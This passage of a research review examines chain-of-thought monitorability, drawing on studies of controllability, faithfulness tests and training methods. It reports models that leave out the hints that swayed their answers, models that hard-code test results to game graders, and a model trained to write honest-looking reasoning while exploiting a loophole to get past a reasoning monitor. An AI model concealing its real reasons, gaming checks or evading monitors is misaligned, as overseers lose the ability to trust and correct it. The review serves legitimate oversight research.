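Supplying one opening token greatly increased compliance when the token could establish a pattern, such as writing in Spanish or numbering. It made almost no difference for instructions to put a marker at the end of a sentence or to leave something out. Part of the gain may come from the model's tendency to continue in the style it has begun, rather than from following the instruction. But compliance was higher with both the instruction and the supplied opening than with the opening alone, so the model was also using the instruction.

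Supplying one token lowered average compliance in the largest model tested, GLM-5.2, from about 63% to about 52%. On numbered sentences, its compliance fell from 77% to 5%. Without a supplied token, GLM dropped its habitual opening, "The question", more readily than the other models dropped theirs. The share of its chains that began this way fell from 77.7% to 30.0% when there was an instruction to follow. The opening therefore limits compliance in some models but not in others, and forcing even a compliant token on a model that starts well by itself can reduce compliance.

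In the second intervention, Van Deventer and colleagues prevented Qwen3-32B and OLMo from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" and let each model choose another first token, without supplying compliant text for it to continue. In some runs, the prompt also included a worked example of compliant reasoning on a different question. The table shows average compliance across the eight instructions, in percent.

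| Model | Instruction only | With example | Usual openings blocked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 26 | 25 | 49 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 6 | 22 | 37 |

Blocking two words raised compliance with the instruction to reason in Spanish from 3% to 51% for Qwen and from 6% to 78% for OLMo. This is the better evidence that the opening matters, because the model had to find a compliant start on its own. In both models, combining blocking with an example raised compliance by more than the sum of their separate gains. For Qwen, an example of capital letters had no effect while the model could still write "Okay", but compliance reached 78% when that opening was also blocked.

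The paper concludes that these interventions mainly help with additions and style. That holds for style, but Qwen's other results fit this conclusion less well. Blocking the usual openings raised Qwen's avoidance of the first person from 14% to 47%, but its compliance with the three additions by only about 6 points on average. Perhaps "Okay" tends to lead into phrases such as "I need to", so blocking it also removes the first person.

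About 93% of the experiment's question-instruction pairs used easy questions from two sets covering common sense and school science. CoT-Control includes much harder problems that call for longer reasoning, and changing the first word may have less effect on reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the first word can determine which method a model uses.

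### One score for different abilities

A single compliance score can hide large differences between instructions. When Van Deventer and colleagues tested twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82% on capital letters and zero on avoiding a word. Gemma 4 31B scored 8% on capitals but avoided the first person 61% of the time.

Among the twelve models, those that did well on one addition or style task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they reverse it.) The correlation between the two suppression tasks was 0.74, while the average correlation between tasks from different groups was −0.29. This suggests that the two groups test separate abilities, and although two suppression tasks are too few to establish this, it is a good reason to report the kinds of instruction separately.

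If obedient reasoning is less useful to overseers, models that score higher on controllability should score lower on monitorability, which is how well someone can identify relevant aspects of a model's behavior. Van Deventer and colleagues checked this with six tests in which a second model read the chain of thought without seeing the final answer. In one test, the second model had to identify the theorems that the first had used to solve physics problems. Monitorability on this test rose with compliance on all six addition and style tasks (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74) and fell with compliance with instructions to avoid a word (−0.55) or the first person (−0.37). Other tests gave weak or mixed results, and in one on moral judgments, every kind of compliance correlated with higher monitorability.

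These correlations support few conclusions. With twelve models, a rank correlation must be above roughly 0.59 or below -0.59 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and the study computed 48 correlations, so some could pass that threshold by chance. The physics scores all lay between 87% and 96%, so small measurement errors could easily have changed the models' ranking. Van Deventer and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and add that none of their tests involved a model deliberately concealing anything.

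### Training can raise compliance

Fine-tuning can apparently improve reasoning models' low compliance with instructions about how to reason. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models on chains that obeyed such instructions. He made these chains by editing ordinary ones, for example by deleting the commas, putting everything in capitals or having another model translate the text. After training on only 240 examples per model, average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

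The training instructions came from a different test, so the models had generalized to some extent. One instruction, to write in capitals, was nearly the same in both tests, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0. Nishimura-Gasparian argues that so little training is more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have taught a new one. The experiments with opening tokens support this, since they raised compliance without any training. Some of the fine-tuning gain may have come from new openings, because an edited chain in capitals or French no longer starts with the usual English word. New openings would not easily explain the improvement in avoiding words, which was among the largest.

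Compliance can also make the reasoning worse. When told to put "meow" between words, the original GPT-OSS-120B considered doing so but never started. The fine-tuned version did it, but wrote no coherent reasoning about the problem. Fine-tuning had mixed effects on accuracy across tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian acknowledges that developers are unlikely to train models to obey such instructions on purpose, but he worries that ordinary training might have the same effect by accident. Scores on CoT-Control rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why. Length strongly affects the score, so it would help to know whether the later models wrote shorter chains.

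OpenAI returned to the question on November 10, 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced the small OLMo model's controllability. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on what the training rewards. OLMo was a single model trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards obedience in the reasoning, so its decline was not reliable evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

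The November study also measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, much as a forced answer with no reasoning does. This ability improved in base models that were better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. A model that can do more without writing can leave more of its work out of the text an overseer reads. Pachocki and colleagues describe this measure and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The case is weaker for controllability, since nobody has yet shown that learning to reason in capitals or without commas makes a model harder to monitor.

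## Whether the written reasoning shows what moved the answer

An overseer reads a chain of thought to find out why a model gave its answer, but cannot easily check whether the text contains the real reason, because nobody has an independent record of what the model responded to. Researchers test this by adding an influence of their own to the prompt, asking the same question in two forms, or removing parts of the reasoning to see what the answer depended on.

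### The hint test

In Anthropic's 2025 hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. The hint may be a user's opinion, a visual pattern or an answer in the prompt's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

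For *Lie to Me*, Richard Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. However, the rates depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Three methods gave rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases, and on hints that gave the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

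Reasoning that never mentions a hint may still have produced the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. They tested three small chat models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the researchers replaced the chains of thought that omitted the hint with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so some of the chains had contributed to the answer. The experiment by Macar and colleagues with a professor's hint also supports this, since copying the reasoning into a prompt without the hint gradually made the hinted answer more likely.

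Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples hardly raised it when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. They take the rise as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete. The rise is of little help to an overseer who reads only one chain, because a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of chains would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16.

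### The same question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that the right answer was Yes to one and No to the other. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

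- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model favored Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was one where this preference led to the wrong answer.

In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs, typically arguing that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 runs, and in the published example it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Each chain of reasoning looks reasonable on its own. In other pairs, models gave the same film different release dates depending on which question they were answering.

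The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful, so most were not due to chance. They acknowledge that a question's wording may change which facts a model recalls, so the reasoning could accurately reflect what the model recalled each time. They consider this less likely because the bias is systematic and probes can partly detect it before the reasoning begins.

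Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% in the hint test. The hint test counts only answers that a hint is known to have changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the many that a model answers correctly both times. Their test also misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent. The low rates for reasoning models therefore show that blatant contradictions are rare on factual comparisons, but the reasoning may still leave out some of what influenced an answer.

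### Three conditions for a faithful chain

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* splits causal faithfulness into three conditions. With P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, they are:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) = −Σ p(a | c) log p(a | c), averaged over chains, is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0.
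- Necessity: the answer changes if someone changes the chain, so p(A | P, do(C = c)) depends on c, where "do" means that the researcher sets the chain.

Some invented cases show how a chain can meet two of these conditions and fail the other.

| Fails only | Case |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The model narrows four options to B or D, then picks one at random. The remaining uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69, and the prompt does not reduce it. If someone changed the text to "A or C", the answer would be one of those. |
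| Completeness | The prompt asks for 8 + 9 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 18. The model works out 17 without mentioning the professor, then answers 18. A reader of the chain would confidently expect 17. The chain still matters, because if it had reached 40, the model would have dismissed the professor's guess and answered 40. |
| Necessity | The model has memorized that 8 + 9 is 17. It writes out a correct addition, but would answer 17 even if someone changed the working to give 16. |

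The conditions are not quite logically independent, although the paper says they are. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so a chain that truly leaves no uncertainty about the answer must be complete. The chain in the professor case can count as sufficient but incomplete only because the researchers measure sufficiency with a separate model as the reader, and that reader can be confident and wrong.

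To measure necessity, they blocked the answer's access to the chain and recorded how far the answer probabilities moved:

D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the tokens of the prompt and of the chain. To check the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. As expected, the sensitivity and sufficiency measures ranked Qwen higher, but the blocking measure ranked the R1 model higher. The researchers conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable. However, acknowledging a hint may instead reflect how complete the chain is, and a model can write a more complete chain while relying on it less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a result consistent with this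 explanation, that models whose reasoning is easier to monitor often pay less attention to it when they write the answer. Neither explanation is secure, because the comparison included only two models.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested necessity in commercial models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They told each model to reason step by step, deleted one sentence, and asked for the answer again, given the question and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They define sufficiency differently from the information-flow account, as the share of sentences that each lead to the same answer when the model sees only the question and that sentence. The table gives results for film-review sentiment and school mathematics, in percent.

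| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Asking for better explanations did not help. When researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but necessity on 100 reviews was 15.4%, against 14.1% with the ordinary prompt. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the ordinary prompt's score ranged from 10.8% to 14.1% across runs. A different prompt raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

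Basu and Chakraborty call most of this reasoning decorative, but a step the model uses can still have low necessity. The model still has the question, so it can redo a missing step or rely on another sentence that makes the same point. The measure can therefore be misleading. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The researchers reply that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to each answer, which they consider absurd. But their formula makes 1,000 the maximum, not the minimum. With just two complete routes, removing any one step would never change the answer.

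The high scores are doubtful too. A model guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time when it saw one sentence. Many of its replies probably contained no readable answer, and the same fault would inflate its necessity score. The paper attributes high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning, but GPT-OSS-120B, which *Lie to Me* lists as trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.3% and 10.9%.

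### Training against text after the answer

Parekh and Goyal's training method, ProFIL, targets temporal faithfulness. Their probe estimates how much of a chain comes after the first point at which a forced answer would be correct. They train the probe once, on a fixed copy of the original model, and then use it to filter rewards during reinforcement learning. If r is the reward for a correct answer and p̄ the probe's average score for the chain, the model receives

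r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for other tasks. A correct answer thus earns nothing if the probe finds too much text after the commitment point. The table compares ProFIL with ordinary reinforcement learning. It gives the percentage of chains that the probe flagged, or of planning blocks in the case of tool use.

| Task | Flagged, ordinary / ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary / ProFIL | Change in length |
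|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6 / 0.0 | 77.8 / 83.0 | −19% |
| Programming | 26.7 / 7.6 | 21.4 / 18.3 | −4% |
| Tool use | 52.7 / 46.8 | 52.9 / 55.9 | −18% |
| General knowledge | 1.6 / 0.8 | 62.4 / 62.4 | +5% |

The number of flagged chains fell clearly and substantially only in programming. In mathematics it fell from three to none, and in general knowledge from eight to four. Parekh and Goyal also claim that programming accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, but those figures are the best scores the models reached at any time during training. On the final test, ProFIL solved four fewer of the 131 problems, a difference that could be due to chance. They ran each condition only once.

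Because the researchers used the same probe in training and to measure the result, they also had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming chains from each model. It rated 73% of ProFIL's chains as faithful, compared with 49% of the others. The probe-based score still counts chains that never produce a correct forced answer as free of theater, so a model can score better by failing more often. Programming accuracy dropped only slightly, however, so this could explain only a little of the improvement.

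### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's behavior. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, sees the chain and the answer and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. The chain scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. When a chain scores 0, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. The reward also discourages claiming an influence that did not exist, because that would mislead the simulator.

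Their main measure combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

G-mean = √(share caught × share cleared)

For GPT-OSS-120B, this rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share caught rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the text. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points.

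This method improves completeness, one part of causal faithfulness. The model may still defer to the professor, but it now discloses that it did. The skill is narrow, since with Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Training on ordinary variations of a question instead of cues improved prediction by only about 2 points, and on two of four question sets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better explanations.

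### Rewarding a link between chain and output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward chains that make a difference to the output. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 chains with their outputs. The researchers then calculate how likely an output o is after its own chain z, compared with its average likelihood after all 16:

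log π(o | z, x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x)]

If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average, the result is log 4, or 1.39. If every chain makes the output equally likely, the result is zero. The model receives this amount, scaled and capped, on top of its reward for the task.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on tasks with loopholes. In a programming task, the model could pass two visible tests by writing in the expected results, which a hidden third test exposed. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. When the researchers also rewarded the model for getting past a monitor that read its reasoning, it learned to write reasoning that looked honest and then exploit the loophole. In mathematics, it began doing this even without that reward. With the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped cheating in programming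 and never started in mathematics. It also cheated less on a third task, translating theorems into a formal language.

GPT-5.4-mini also rated how fully the final chains explained the output, from 0 to 4. Compared with training under the monitor alone, the new reward raised the score from 1.67 to 2.60 in programming and from 0.97 to 2.47 in translating theorems, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with an ordinary reward. When the prompt explained how the reward worked, it scored 90.0% and 89.8%, respectively.

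This objective also serves causal faithfulness, and comes closest to necessity because it compares the output's probability after different chains. It does not require the chain to give the real reasons. Anwar and colleagues prove that if Y is what an overseer wants to know, such as whether the model cheated, reading the chain can raise an ideal overseer's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). The quantity they reward is larger than the one in this bound:

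I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The reward can therefore grow through the last term alone, which covers details of the output that the overseer does not care about. The simplest way to raise that term is to copy the answer into the chain. In the science experiment, 3.8% of chains contained the answer at least twice under the standard prompt, compared with 55.1% when the model was told in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers. The researchers consider gaming rare because a judge found explicit attempts in only about 1% of chains. But copying makes an output easier to predict without explaining it, even when the model does not write that it is copying deliberately.

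### Shorter reasoning is not necessarily more faithful

Shorter chains are not necessarily more faithful, even in the temporal sense, although shortening could remove reasoning written after the answer is settled. In the ProFIL experiments, Parekh and Goyal trained another model with a length penalty instead of the probe. Its programming chains were 8% shorter than those from ordinary training, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them, compared with 26.7% after ordinary training. The increase falls just short of statistical significance, but there is no sign of a reduction. On general knowledge, ProFIL halved the number of flagged chains while making the average chain longer.

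The evidence on whether longer chains of thought are more causally faithful is mixed. Anthropic found that chains that concealed a hint were longer than those that disclosed it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and the contradictions they studied (r = 0.009). Hase and Potts improved disclosure while average length fell from 137 words to 133, but length rose to 187 when they used reinforcement learning without rewriting.

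The inference also fails in principle. Suppose a model adopts a professor's hint before it starts reasoning, then writes ten sentences of unrelated justification. Removing all ten would remove the text written after commitment, but the reader would still not learn about the hint. If the tenth sentence had admitted the hint's influence, removing it would make the account worse. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful, and that reasoning written before it can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that early commitment and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. Answers that stayed the same with or without reasoning were most common where the model's initial belief was strong, and unfaithful reasoning was more likely where it was weak.

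### Whether a change of answer appears in the text

No study has shown that any of these training methods makes a model report a change of answer at the point where it happens. The closest example comes from Hase and Potts. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and said she thought it was not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned her opinion and answered No, but did not write that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered No.

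The apparent change of mind is untested, because nobody forced the model to answer before and after that sentence. The model may have favored No from the first word and learned from the rewritten chains to write its deference as a late switch. The text would then name the real influence on the answer but place it too late.

Parekh and Goyal state that ProFIL preserves self-correction because the filter targets only text after the first correct forced answer. They give one example, a school mathematics problem in which the model writes 1,200 and then corrects it to 200. They did not count such corrections before and after training. Their rule could also discourage some corrections. If a model reaches 200, wrongly switches to 1,200 and then returns to 200, the rule counts the whole detour as theater, including the correction.

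The training methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* make shortcuts visible in a model's written reasoning. One method lets only the reasoning chain's tokens contribute directly to the model's updates. In a code-repair task, models trained in the ordinary way often hard-coded the expected test results, but their reasoning almost never showed it. Models trained with this method usually included the table of expected results in their reasoning too. They still hard-coded the results, and the researchers did not track when the models committed to doing so.

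A direct test would force the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, both before and after training, and find the points where its answer changed permanently. It would then count how many of these changes the model acknowledged within a few sentences, and how many changes the model announced that did not appear in the forced answers. Words such as "wait" would not be enough to show a change, since they only loosely track shifts in the probe's reading. The problems on which R1 models silently corrected a planted error in their final reply would be a good place to start, because the answer in the reply differs from the one the reasoning reached.
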